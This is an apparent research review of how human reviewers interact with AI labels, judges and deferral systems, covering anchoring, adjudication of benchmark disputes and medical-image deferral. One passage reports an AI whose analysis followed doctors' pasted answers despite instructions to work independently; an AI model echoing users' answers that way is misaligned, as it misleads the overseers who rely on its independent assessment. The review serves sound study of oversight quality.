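Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs with 199 people, who looked at photos of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace. In one design, they answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could revise their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. The AI was simulated and was right 75% of the time.

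| Condition | Correct ingredient, all meals | Correct ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing (three designs combined) | 57% | 27% |

The forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy barely changed. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting or clicking to see the AI's suggestion. People also found these designs more complex than seeing the suggestion immediately.

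A wrong AI assessment can lead people to abandon a correct judgment. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to judge whether defendants were guilty from witness statements. In one of the three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Among people who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66.2% were right at first, but only 43.2% were right in their final verdict after seeing it. Among people who had to confirm or change the AI's assessment without judging the case first, 34.2% were right, which was not a statistically significant difference from 43.2%.

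Of the 74 people in the answer-first group, only ten ended up agreeing with the AI's mistake. Another 32 ended with the right verdict, and the other 32 chose "medium" probability of guilt. The wrong advice mostly made people unsure, and a team that counted only how often reviewers agreed with the AI could easily miss that effect.

In other settings, people hardly change their first answers. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. The researchers favoured X-rays on which earlier experts had disagreed, so the set somewhat resembles an escalated one. Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output changed only about 5% of the diagnoses on which they disagreed with it. On the findings with the most reliable reference labels, they were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared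 with 62% for radiologists who saw its output from the start. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. With so few radiologists, these differences could easily be chance.

*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) also found that people who had already judged a claim tended to keep their answer after seeing a first explanation, whether or not it was accurate. Asking reviewers to answer first can therefore protect them from bad advice but also make them ignore good advice.

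Protecting reviewers' first answers from the AI's influence isn't worth much if the AI is better than the reviewers. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult an AI before or after making their own diagnoses. Those who saw the AI first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, but the difference was not significant. However, the AI-first group did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, compared with 75% for doctors without it. The AI was weaker than the raters on the escalated fact-checking sentences, so there is more reason to protect the raters' first answers there.

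The doctors' study also found that the AI's analysis seemed to follow the answers the doctors had pasted in with the case, even though the researchers had told it to analyse the case independently. The same problem could affect any design in which the reviewer answers first, so the interface should keep the reviewer's answer from the AI until the AI has given its own.

A team that has collected an independent answer could also use it without showing the reviewer the AI's verdict. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared this approach with giving advice, using ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions. If the first person and the AI agreed, their answer stood; otherwise, a second person who had seen neither answer broke the tie. This was 4.45 points more accurate on average than letting one person decide with the AI's advice.

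People who disagreed with the AI's advice adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, while independent tie-breakers agreed with it in 71%. The people given advice rejected more of the AI's mistakes, 80% compared with 47% for the tie-breakers. Tie-breaking was more accurate on average because the AI was right 77% of the time across the datasets. Berger and colleagues' average may therefore not apply to escalated items, where the AI may be right less often.

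A rough calculation suggests that a second newcomer would still help on the 280 fact-checking sentences. An unassisted newcomer and the AI would disagree on about 117 of them, and the newcomer would be right on about 68 of those. If a second newcomer broke each tie, and the two newcomers made independent mistakes within each group of sentences, about 77 of the 117 final labels would be right. Accuracy on the escalated set would rise from 67% to about 70%, and each additional correct label would take roughly 14 more ratings. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because raters who find the same sentences hard tend to make the same mistakes.

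## Annotators who see the AI's label before giving their own

Many annotation tools let a model fill in labels before a person sees the item. *CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists five, including Label Studio and Prodigy, in which experts can accept or edit the model's labels. Teams often use the resulting labels as reference labels to score models, so when an annotator copies a model's wrong label, that mistake is counted as correct. Copying also makes annotators agree with one another more often, which can make the labels look more reliable even as they become less accurate.

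### Relabelling the items a verifier picks out

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*, built an escalation pipeline and tested what to show its human annotators. A language model labels each text and explains its choice. A second model, the verifier, scores every label, and people relabel the items with the lowest scores.

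The verifier uses 150 features, of which 70 describe the text (its readability, for example), 7 the label and 73 the explanation. It found wrong labels more accurately than a baseline that, like an ordinary confidence threshold, used only the language model's probabilities.

People then relabelled items in one of three ways: with no help, with the model's label, or with its label and explanation. One task used pairs of sentences from SNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence implies another. The other asked what stance a text takes on an issue. Megagon Labs, whose researchers took part in the study, reports that the effect depended on whether the model's label was right:

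- Where it was right, people were more accurate the more help they saw.
- Where it was wrong, seeing it made people less accurate, and adding the explanation made no difference.

Across all SNLI items, people who saw both the label and the explanation were the most accurate. On the stance task, the three groups did not differ significantly.

Whether showing the label helps overall depends on how often it is right. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, seeing the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict together raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 17 where the AI was wrong. With effects of that size, showing the label raises overall accuracy only if the label is right on more than about 53% of items.

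Showing annotators the AI's labels can become harmful as a team improves its verifier. If 60% of the items the verifier sends to people have correct labels, showing those labels would raise accuracy by about 2 points. If a better verifier brings that share down to 40%, showing them would lower accuracy by about 4 points.

### Suggestions on tasks without a right answer

On subjective tasks, AI suggestions can change the standard for a correct label. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 people recruited through Prolific for *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. The main experiment used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about vaccines and community support during the COVID-19 pandemic. Annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "not wanting to get the virus", and could apply several to one quote.

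Five people annotated each quote without help. Other groups of five saw GPT-4's labels in one of three formats: a plain list, a list that named AI as the source, or highlights already on the form. The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that annotators also applied.

| Annotators who applied the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
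| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The share more than doubled at the usual majority threshold in every format, including the one that told people the suggestions came from AI. Inattention doesn't seem to explain this, since annotators failed 11.6% of simple comprehension questions across all conditions, with no significant difference between those with and without suggestions. Annotators with suggestions also reported more confidence in their answers.

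The change was large enough to alter what a researcher would conclude. Unassisted annotators applied "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotes, making it the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions in a plain list applied it to 19, making it tied for second most common.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored the same model labels against each set of majority labels, using F1. This measure combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of right labels that it finds, and a perfect match scores 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against those from annotators who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1 scored 0.44 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against those from annotators who had seen Llama's suggestions.

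Some of that increase could be real improvement. People who have to check 20 possible labels will overlook some, and a suggestion can remind them. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) had annotators label what short texts reveal about the speaker. For most labels, an expert later confirmed over 90% of the cases the annotators had marked, but they had often found only about half of the cases that existed. In one case they missed, the model labelled a speaker as vegetarian based on a remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. These items were chosen because the model and the annotators disagreed, so omissions were probably rarer in the full collection.

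Nobody had an independent ruling on the New York quotes, so there is no way to tell how much of the increase was improvement. GPT-4's score of 0.47 may be too low, and its score of 0.79 may be too high.

An older experiment on grammar did check which labels were better. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) studied parsers, programs that mark how the words in a sentence depend on each other. For each of 360 sentences, one student annotated from scratch, another corrected that annotation, and two more corrected the output of two different parsers. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a parser had produced the analysis they were correcting.

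Each parser got about 82% of words right when scored against the human-made labels, 88–89% against labels made by correcting its own output, and 84–85% against labels made by correcting the other parser's output. So suggestions from one tool can also raise the scores of similar tools. This may apply to language models too, since GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more than either agreed with the unassisted annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' study.

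In this case, the suggestions made the labels worse. A fifth student, who did not know the source of the labels either, preferred the human-made version in 57–64% of the disagreements. That share rose to 74–85% where a reviewer had approved an analysis that only one of the parsers had produced. These students had two months of training and months of full-time practice, so anchoring affects trained annotators as well as inexperienced crowd workers.

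### Reviewers of video ads who saw a judge's flags

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company reviews 15-second product ads made by AI. A generated scene might show the product incorrectly, for example by adding a pocket to trousers or putting a suitcase's wheel in the wrong place. Five reviewers went through 120 ads (562 scenes) and answered questions about the product, scenes, script and captions. The AI judges' findings appeared beside the questions. Reviewers had to accept or reject each finding, and accepting one copied it into their answer.

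The AI judges drew reviewers' attention to particular scenes, much as a pre-filled label does. They did not decide which ads to escalate, because people reviewed every ad.

Agreement among reviewers of the same ad varied widely by question. The kappas below come from the ads with three reviews, and the other figures come from 60 ads that the researchers studied more closely.

| Question | Kappa | Share of items the judges flagged | Share that most reviewers marked |
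|---|---|---|---|
| Which scenes to replace | 0.80 | 25% | 33% |
| Product wrong | 0.61 | 68% | 58% |
| Script problem | 0.26 | 3% | 5% |
| Caption placement | 0.11 | No judge shown | 5% |

Kappa was high on the two questions for which the judges raised many findings and low on the two for which they raised few or none. A shared cue would produce this pattern, but the rarity of script and caption problems also lowers kappa. If individual reviewers marked problems about as often as the majority did, raw agreement was around 81% on the product and over 90% on scripts and captions. The 0.80 is also less reliable because the form automatically proposed replacing a scene when a reviewer marked its product wrong, so the two questions were not independent.

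A comparison on the same question is more informative. Two reviewers later went through the 60 ads without seeing any findings. One was new to the ads, and the other had reviewed them two weeks earlier with the findings on screen. Their kappa on the product was only 0.17. Their raw agreement must also have been lower, at about 67% compared with 81%, so the difference is not only due to how kappa treats rare problems. However, this comparison is based on a single pair of reviewers.

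Reviewers also marked more problems when the findings were on screen. With the findings, most reviewers marked the product wrong in 58% of the scenes. Without them, the two reviewers marked 33% and 19%. The reviewer who did both marked 57% the first time, with the findings, and 19% the second time, without them. That reviewer also marked all seven script lines that the script judge had flagged when the findings were shown, but only one of the seven when they were hidden.

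The extra marks could be defects that people would otherwise have missed, or false alarms that they accepted from the judge. These ads have no independent labels, but the share of defective scenes can be estimated from the product judge's accuracy on other ads. People had labelled 120 scenes from those other ads without seeing the judge's output. The judge flagged 26 of the 29 scenes they labelled defective and 30 of the 91 they labelled clean. It flagged 68% of the scenes in the 60 ads, so if it was equally accurate there, about 62% of all the scenes in the 60 ads were defective. That is close to the 58% that reviewers marked with its help and far above the share they marked alone.

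The estimate is fragile, however, because the 120 scenes left out 26 that the labellers disagreed on, which were probably harder to judge. If the judge wrongly flagged half of the clean scenes in the 60 ads, instead of a third, only about 45% of the scenes were defective. Reviewers with findings would then have marked too many scenes, and reviewers without them too few. In both scenarios, reviewers without findings missed many defective scenes.

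Reviewers accepted 75% of the product judge's findings but rejected 153 of the pronunciation judge's 187 flags. The pronunciation judge had also been unreliable in an earlier test, where only 28 of its 90 flags were right.

### What marks by a single reviewer say about missed defects

On scenes that more than one reviewer saw, reviewers marked 29 product problems that the judge had not flagged, and 26 of these were marked by only one reviewer. Of the 260 problems that the judge had flagged, only 30 were marked by just one reviewer. Agarwaal and colleagues take this as a sign that defects are easy to miss unless something points to them.

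Every reviewer saw the same finding and had to vote on it, so the low figure for flagged problems is weak evidence that people would have noticed those problems themselves. The newcomer who worked without seeing the findings marked only 38% of the scenes that most reviewers marked while the findings were on screen.

The high figure for unflagged problems could mean that two reviewers missed a real defect or that one reviewer raised a false alarm. Of the 29 problems, 26 had a mark from only one reviewer. If all 29 were real, we would expect about that share if each of the three reviewers had a 10% chance of noticing any unflagged defect. But all three would then miss 73% of the defects, so there would be about 107 in total. The judge left only roughly 110 of these scenes unflagged, so nearly every one would have to be defective, which is hard to believe, especially since only 3 of the 64 unflagged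 scenes in the independently labelled set were defective. Some of the 26 lone marks were therefore probably false alarms.

These counts also exclude any defect that both the judge and all the reviewers missed. To estimate how many there were, someone would have to examine a sample of the unmarked scenes more carefully than the reviewers did.

The 60 ads give no consistent sign that people search less carefully where the judge has raised no flag. About 90 of the scenes had no product flag. Without the judge's findings, the newcomer marked about 24 of these scenes and the returning reviewer about 4. With the findings on screen, all the reviewers together probably marked about 17.

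### How a shared cue raises agreement and lowers accuracy

The agreement figures above don't show whether the judge's findings made reviewers more accurate. Agreement can rise while accuracy falls, as a simple calculation shows. Take a yes-or-no question and two reviewers who are each right 65% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5%

Now suppose each reviewer sees a verdict that is right 55% of the time and copies it on 40% of items. Each reviewer's accuracy becomes

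0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 61%.

If the reviewers choose independently which verdicts to copy, both copy on 16% of items, where they always agree. On 48%, one copies and the other decides alone. They agree on 51.5% of these, because that is how often an independent reviewer matches the verdict. On the remaining 36%, both decide alone and agree 54.5% of the time. Overall agreement is

0.16 × 1 + 0.48 × 0.515 + 0.36 × 0.545 = 60.3%.

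The calculation assumes that each reviewer's own mistakes are independent of the other's and of the AI's, and that reviewers copy the AI's verdict equally often whether it is right or wrong. If both reviewers copy the verdict on the same items, perhaps because both find those items hard, their agreement rises much further.

| | Accuracy of one reviewer | Agreement between two | Kappa, if both labels are equally common | Accuracy of a majority of three |
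|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verdict shown | 65% | 54.5% | 0.09 | 72% |
| Each copies on 40% of items, chosen independently | 61% | 60.3% | 0.21 | 64% |
| All copy on the same 40% | 61% | 72.7% | 0.45 | 65% |

Copying lowers the accuracy of the majority label by about 7 or 8 points, compared with 4 for a single reviewer, because a majority vote can't cancel an error that several people have copied from the AI. In the last row, kappa is five times as high as without the verdict, which a team could easily mistake for proof of better labels. Copying would also hide disagreement about items that have two reasonable answers.

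More accurate verdicts would raise agreement too. If the verdicts were right 80% of the time and each reviewer independently copied them on 40% of items, agreement would rise to 64% and accuracy to 71%. An increase in agreement therefore shows that reviewers are giving the same answers more often, but not whether those answers are correct. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bias in the Loop* that studies reporting high quality from pre-filled labels have often measured quality by agreement.

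The same copying inflates the judge's score. The 55%-accurate judge would agree with an independent reviewer on 51.5% of items, but with a reviewer who copies it 40% of the time, it would agree on 71%. A team that used the copying reviewer's labels as its reference would think the judge was doing well on the escalated items and might conclude that human review was no longer necessary.

### When the time saved is worth it

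Pre-filled labels can save a lot of time. Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, had two people check a model's labels on 40 Polish texts, with 24 yes-or-no judgments about emotion and tone for each. When the researchers hid the model's labels, annotation took about 50% longer and agreement fell only slightly. They decided to keep showing the labels. The experiment was too small to detect a moderate anchoring effect, and it had no independent reference labels to measure accuracy against.

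Seeing the AI's labels first saved annotators no time in the two larger studies. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators spent 54 seconds on a quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Reviews of the video ads took a median of 2.9 minutes without the AI's findings and 4.1 minutes with them, since reviewers had to vote on every finding. The extra time does not explain why reviewers marked more problems when they saw findings. Even in reviews without findings that took at least 4.1 minutes, reviewers marked the product as wrong in only 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for most reviewers who saw findings on the same ads.

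The findings may also have helped by keeping one reviewer's attention from fading. Without them, the returning reviewer marked the product wrong in 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads and 12% in the last 20, while the median time per review fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With findings, the same reviewer had marked 61% of scenes in the first 20 ads and 59% in the last 20. But the newcomer's marking held steady without findings.

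Where pre-filled labels do save time, some of the saving may come from people accepting labels they should have corrected. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions for emissions figures taken from tables in company reports. When people had to do extra work to correct an error they had flagged, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonus payments for good performance had no consistent effect. A review form could easily have the same problem if accepting a label takes one click and correcting it takes several.

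A team could use the time it saves by showing the label to add more reviewers, but that may not make up for the copying. If blind review takes 50% longer, as in Langner and colleagues' test, three reviews with the label shown take as long as two blind ones. In the example above, a majority vote of three reviewers who copy the label on 40% of items is 64–65% accurate, no better than a single blind reviewer at 65%.

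Skipping human review can save much more time. Yuan (2025), in *A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation Using Multi-LLM Consensus*, reports that combining several models' labels with human review cut annotation time by 32% to 100%, where a 100% cut means people did no work. An escalation pipeline saves time in the same way on the items it doesn't escalate, which leaves time for slower, blind review of the rest.

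Pre-filled labels make the most sense when the model is more accurate than the annotators, which happens less often on escalated items. When the annotators are more accurate, showing them the label helps only if they follow it more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

A model's label can still be useful on hard items after people have given their own. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), which relabelled the ImageNet photo collection, annotators looked again at a set of difficult images on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them. In about half of the cases, they decided that GPT-4o was right or added its label to theirs, and in the rest they kept their own answer. If they had started from GPT-4o's labels, they might have left some of its mistakes in place.

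## Experts ruling on benchmark items that AI judges dispute

Besides items on which an AI judge has low confidence, a team can escalate items on which two judges disagree or a judge contradicts the dataset's existing label. An expert then makes a final ruling (adjudication), which usually becomes the reference label. Measured against that label, the expert is always right, so the gain formula can't show whether the ruling was correct. Checking that requires outside evidence, such as a second expert independently reaching the same answer or a calculation anyone can repeat.

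That evidence is good for questions of logic, mathematics and code, but much weaker where the expert has to judge how much something matters or guess at information the item leaves out.

### How one team ruled on 163 disputes

In the pipeline that Li and colleagues tested, a cheap judge called JEV passes the items it is uncertain about to GPT-6 Astra, a far more expensive model. To find out whether the two judges' different scores came from errors by the judges or errors in the benchmark labels, the researchers took 990 items: 350 from JudgeBench, 400 from RewardBench and 240 from HaluEval, where the task is to decide whether evidence supports an answer. At least one judge disagreed with the benchmark's label on 163 items. A member of the research team, not an outside specialist, ruled on all 163.

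The same annotator also ruled on 20 controls, items on which both judges had matched the label. The researchers gave every item a meaningless ID, hid its label and the judges' verdicts, and shuffled the order of the answers in each pair, so the annotator couldn't tell a control from a disputed item. The annotator could look things up, use a calculator and run code, but could not ask a language model. For pairs of answers, the options included "both acceptable", "neither acceptable" and "cannot determine", which the researchers counted together as indecisive.

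The plan was for a second person to review all 183 items, but Claude Fable 5.1 did so instead and disagreed with the annotator on 39. One of the paper's authors settled those 39, knowing the overall results so far but not the labels or verdicts on individual items.

| | JudgeBench | RewardBench | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The judges disagreed with each other** | 69 | 29 | 10 |
| Ruling for GPT-6 | 57 | 17 | 8 |
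| Ruling for JEV | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Indecisive | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| **Both judges contradicted the label** | 15 | 14 | 26 |
| Ruling for the label | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Ruling for the judges | 1 | 5 | 24 |
| Indecisive | 10 | 5 | 1 |

The value of these rulings depends on which judge's verdicts they replace. Sending the 69 disputes to this person would have corrected 57 verdicts on JudgeBench for a team that used JEV alone, but only one for a team that used GPT-6 alone.

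### Why the JudgeBench rulings are credible

JudgeBench's own labels, which the annotator couldn't see, support the annotator's rulings. The ruling matched the label in 57 of the 58 disputes between the judges that ended in a clear ruling. Guessing would have produced about 29 matches.

Rulings were clearest where the annotator could work out the answer. On reasoning, mathematics and coding, rulings favoured GPT-6 by 43 to 0, and only 4 of the 47 were indecisive. On questions of expert knowledge, they favoured it by 14 to 1, but 7 of the 22 were indecisive. An annotator can run a program to see whether it works, but even a careful non-specialist with reference works may be unable to settle a question about an unfamiliar field.

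The second pass is the weak point because it rechecked only the rulings that Claude disagreed with. If the annotator and Claude made the same mistake, it stayed in the data. The second pass could also have shifted the final rulings towards answers that language models tend to give, which would help GPT-6.

The nudge can't explain the JudgeBench result. Claude and the annotator disagreed on 15 of the 91 items. Even if all 15 were disputes that the annotator had first decided for JEV and the author then gave to GPT-6, the annotator would still have favoured GPT-6 by 42 to 16. The RewardBench result is less certain. Claude and the annotator disagreed on 21 of the 50 items, with a kappa of 0.29, so the 17–5 result may depend heavily on how the author settled the conflicts. Many of these preference comparisons also have no right answer.

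### What the stronger judge's errors looked like

According to JudgeBench's labels, GPT-6 got 24 of the 350 items wrong. Experts confirmed the label on five of these and agreed with GPT-6 on two, but their rulings on the other 17 were indecisive. On the 60 items that only JEV got wrong, just four rulings were indecisive.

So for most of GPT-6's supposed errors, an annotator who had time and tools and couldn't see any AI verdict was unable to say which answer was better. This may become typical of escalated items as judges improve, because the easy mistakes disappear and the remaining questions mostly have two defensible answers or none. If the annotator had been forced to pick a winner, those 17 rulings would have been close to random, and the final labels wouldn't have shown which ones they were.

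### When the existing label is wrong

Adjudication had a larger effect on HaluEval. JEV and GPT-6 agreed with each other but not with the label on 26 items, and the experts rejected the label on 24 of them. Nearly all of these were answers labelled as hallucinated that the evidence supported. Correcting the labels moved GPT-6 from slightly behind JEV to ahead of it. JEV's score rose from 87.5% to 95.8%, and GPT-6's rose from 86.7% to 98.3%.

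Two judges that agree against a label can still be wrong, though. On JudgeBench, only one of the 15 labels they both contradicted was wrong. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) found similar variation when four language models checked factual-consistency datasets for errors. In a dataset of dialogue answers, the models disputed 34% of the labels, and experts found 21% of all labels wrong. In a dataset of paraphrases, the models disputed 23%, and experts found 6% of all labels wrong. The models' confidence helped to separate correct challenges from mistaken ones. When it exceeded 95%, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were errors.

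Reviewing only the disputed items biases the results in favor of the system that disputes them. Each of these items already counts as an error for that system, so corrections can raise its score but never lower it. Experts don't see the items where the model and the label share a mistake. GPT-4's measured accuracy rose from 73% to 83% after Nahum and colleagues' corrections, and some of that rise might disappear if experts checked the undisputed items too.

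Li and colleagues' controls were meant to catch this problem, and none of the 20 labels turned out to be wrong, though two rulings were indecisive. But with only 20 items, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, which would mean more than 100 wrong labels among the 827 undisputed items.

### What a second expert adds

The experts in Nahum and colleagues' study were two of its authors. They separately labeled 222 disputed examples without seeing the original labels or the models' answers, then discussed the ones on which they differed. They agreed on 75.7% of examples before the discussion (kappa 0.49) and 93.2% after it (kappa 0.85).

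The two experts disagreed on about 54 of the 222 examples and resolved about 39 of those disagreements. If the resolutions were right, either expert working alone would have mislabelled around 20 examples with no sign of error, and would also have given confident-looking labels to the 15 that the pair never resolved.

Experts, particularly colleagues, can reach agreement because one gives way to the other, not only because they find the right answer. The direction of the changes here is reassuring, because in 69% of them an expert switched from "consistent" to "inconsistent" after the other spotted a contradiction between the text and its source. Contradictions are easy to miss, so a second reader helps, and once one expert points out a contradiction, the other can check it.

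### Can one person's ruling count as the truth?

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, relied on a single reviewer. They produced a long report on 25 topics, from Amtrak to sourdough baking, containing 624 pairs of a claim and a cited source. They altered about 60% of the claims, for example by adding wrong dates or citing a source on another subject. Six AI judges then decided whether each source was relevant to its claim and whether it supported the claim. The judges split on 378 of the 1,248 decisions, 263 about relevance and 115 about factual support. Of these splits, 44% had one dissenting judge and 12% were even.

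One person reviewed all the judges' decisions and ruled on the cases where they disagreed. Individual judges matched this person's rulings on 38–85% of the disagreements about relevance and 43–67% of those about factual support. Leung and colleagues conclude that no single model is dependable on such cases and that human adjudication is essential.

The conclusion assumes that the reviewer was right, but match rates can't show that. Suppose a judge and the reviewer match on about two-thirds of yes-or-no decisions. The reviewer could be right every time and the judge 67% of the time. Or each could be right 80% of the time and err independently, and they would then match on 68%. Human review would add 33 points of accuracy in the first case and nothing in the second.

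Leung and colleagues report no second reviewer, no measure of the reviewer's consistency and no qualifications. They also did not hide the AI judges' decisions from the reviewer, who may have leaned towards the majority. They knew which claims they had altered, so as a check they could have counted how often the reviewer accepted a false one. Wrongly rejected claims would be harder to count, because an unaltered claim can also have a poor citation. The final labels marked only 18.4% of claims as supported, even though about 40% were unaltered.

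Much of the reviewer's work on relevance was deciding what the instructions meant. The instructions covered both whether a source was on the claim's topic and whether it provided supporting information. One claim called the Taylor series a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook that correctly defines it as an infinite one. The textbook is on topic but contradicts the claim, and sources like this caused most of the disagreements over relevance. One judge matched the reviewer only 38% of the time on this yes-or-no question, which is worse than chance, so it was probably following a different reading of the instructions fairly consistently. The eight judges that the researchers later tested each rated between 43% and 72% of sources as relevant, compared with 79% in the final labels.

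For those items, the reviewer's ruling is legitimate because somebody has to choose a reading, and that choice is then correct by convention. But a team needs to choose only once. One extra sentence in the instructions might have prevented many of the 263 splits and left the reviewer more time to judge factual support, where a ruling can be wrong.

### Psychologists who could not settle the labels

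In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) asked experts to choose between human and AI labels, but the experts' choices did not settle which were better. The labels identified cognitive distortions, which are habits of biased thinking, such as concluding from one failed interview that you will never get a job. GPT-4 labelled messages from a therapy question-and-answer collection five times each, and the researchers kept labels that appeared in at least four of the five runs. They then drew 101 messages on which GPT-4's labels differed from the original human ones. Two practising clinicians and a psychology researcher saw both sets of labels in random order, without being told which set was which. They could choose either set, both or neither, or partly agree with one.

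All three experts sided with GPT-4 about as often as with the original annotators, but they agreed little with one another on individual messages (kappa of 0.20). One expert rejected both labels for 45% of the messages, while the others did so for 5% and 9%. A team that hired only one of them would have thrown out either nearly half of its disputed labels or less than a tenth, depending on which expert it chose, and would not have known that the choice mattered.

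Sharma and colleagues think the messages were partly to blame. Many describe events or feelings but not what the writer thought about them. In one, a woman recounts four years in an abusive marriage. The original label was overgeneralization, and GPT-4's labels were emotional reasoning and all-or-nothing thinking. A therapist would ask her questions before choosing a label. The experts couldn't ask her anything, and more time or a larger panel wouldn't have supplied the missing thoughts.

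GPT-4 was much more consistent, with a kappa of 0.78 between its runs, but that is a poor reason to prefer its labels, because five runs of one model share any biases the model has. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that a quality-control method can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label if it treats judgments with a shared bias as independent.

### Scientists judging criticisms of papers

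Expertise and time didn't remove disagreement in a much larger study of peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. A second scientist independently rated 908 of the criticisms. The scientists worked on papers in their own subfields and spent 469 hours in total, or about seven minutes per rating. If a scientist called a criticism incorrect, the later questions didn't apply, so fewer criticisms have two ratings on those questions.

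| Question | Criticisms rated twice | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the criticism correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it (three levels)? | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Does it give enough evidence? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Kappa is low for correctness and evidence partly because most answers were "yes". AC1 also corrects for chance, but its estimate of chance agreement on a yes-or-no question is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of "yes" answers. This estimate is small when p is close to 1.

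Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 and call the agreement on correctness almost perfect. That seems too generous if the purpose is to catch bad criticisms, because most of the agreement was on criticisms that both raters called correct. The figures in the table imply that scientists called roughly 11–12% of the criticisms incorrect, and the two raters differed on 14.2%. So the two raters agreed on only about a quarter of the criticisms that at least one of them called incorrect.

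The lower agreement on significance, at 0.44 even by AC1, is easier to understand. Two scientists can agree that a figure lacks error bars but disagree about how much that matters, because they want different things from the paper. The researchers didn't select these criticisms for being disputed by AI systems, so agreement on an escalated set could well be lower.

### Letting the expert decline

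Engineers agreed more often when they had explicit rules and could decline to answer. *OneCodeReviewBench* (Mohebifar and Bit, 2026) uses small code-review cases that state which files count, what the program runs on and how to choose between the answers. One author reviewed 150 cases, and two paid engineers reviewed 50 each from the same packet, without seeing the stored answers or any AI predictions. Of the 100 cases with two reviewers, 85 got matching answers and seven got different ones. The second reviewer abstained on the other eight, several times because the language or framework was unfamiliar.

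When both reviewers answered, they agreed 92% of the time. If reviewers had not been allowed to abstain, the team would have received eight more answers, some of them guesses, and could not have told them apart from the other 92.

The reason for abstaining also determines what to do next. If the engineer doesn't know the language, the case should go to someone who does. If the case lacks a rule, no engineer can answer it properly and the author has to repair it. Mohebifar and Bit found such a gap in the one case out of 150 where the author's answer differed from the stored one. The packet had left out a rule about nested code. They found a second incomplete case in the packet, searched the related cases and repaired 36.

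The reviewers' near-perfect match with the stored answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model, GPT-6-Sol, wrote those answers and the reviewers may have used AI tools themselves. Mohebifar and Bit allowed such tools and did not record their use. Li and colleagues banned language models, so their annotator's agreement with JudgeBench's labels is more informative.

When experts are allowed to decline, some items are left without a ruling, and how a team handles those items can change its results. Mohebifar and Bit kept theirs in a queue for further review. Li and colleagues used the benchmark's label whenever a ruling was indecisive, which gives GPT-6 an accuracy of 93.7% on JudgeBench. Excluding the 21 disputed items with indecisive rulings would raise that to 98.5%.

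## Specialists reading medical images with an AI's suggestion or deferral

Medical scans allow a firmer test of expert reviewers than disputed benchmark items do, because a biopsy or several years of follow-up can show who was right. Experience gives specialists some protection against an AI's mistakes, but in a controlled experiment, even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Deferring uncertain scans to specialists looks more promising, although much of the evidence comes from simulations that reuse old readings.

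Screening studies report two kinds of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a reader flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the reader clears.

### How CoDoC learns which scans to defer

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, which adds deferral to an existing diagnostic AI without changing it. The AI scores each scan for how likely disease is, and CoDoC uses only that score to choose between the AI's verdict and a clinician's.

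To learn the rule, CoDoC needs past cases for which three things are known: the AI's score, the clinician's verdict and the true outcome. It then estimates what deferring would gain and lose at each score. Where the AI's verdict is "healthy", the calculation amounts to

advantage of deferring = w × C − (1 − w) × F

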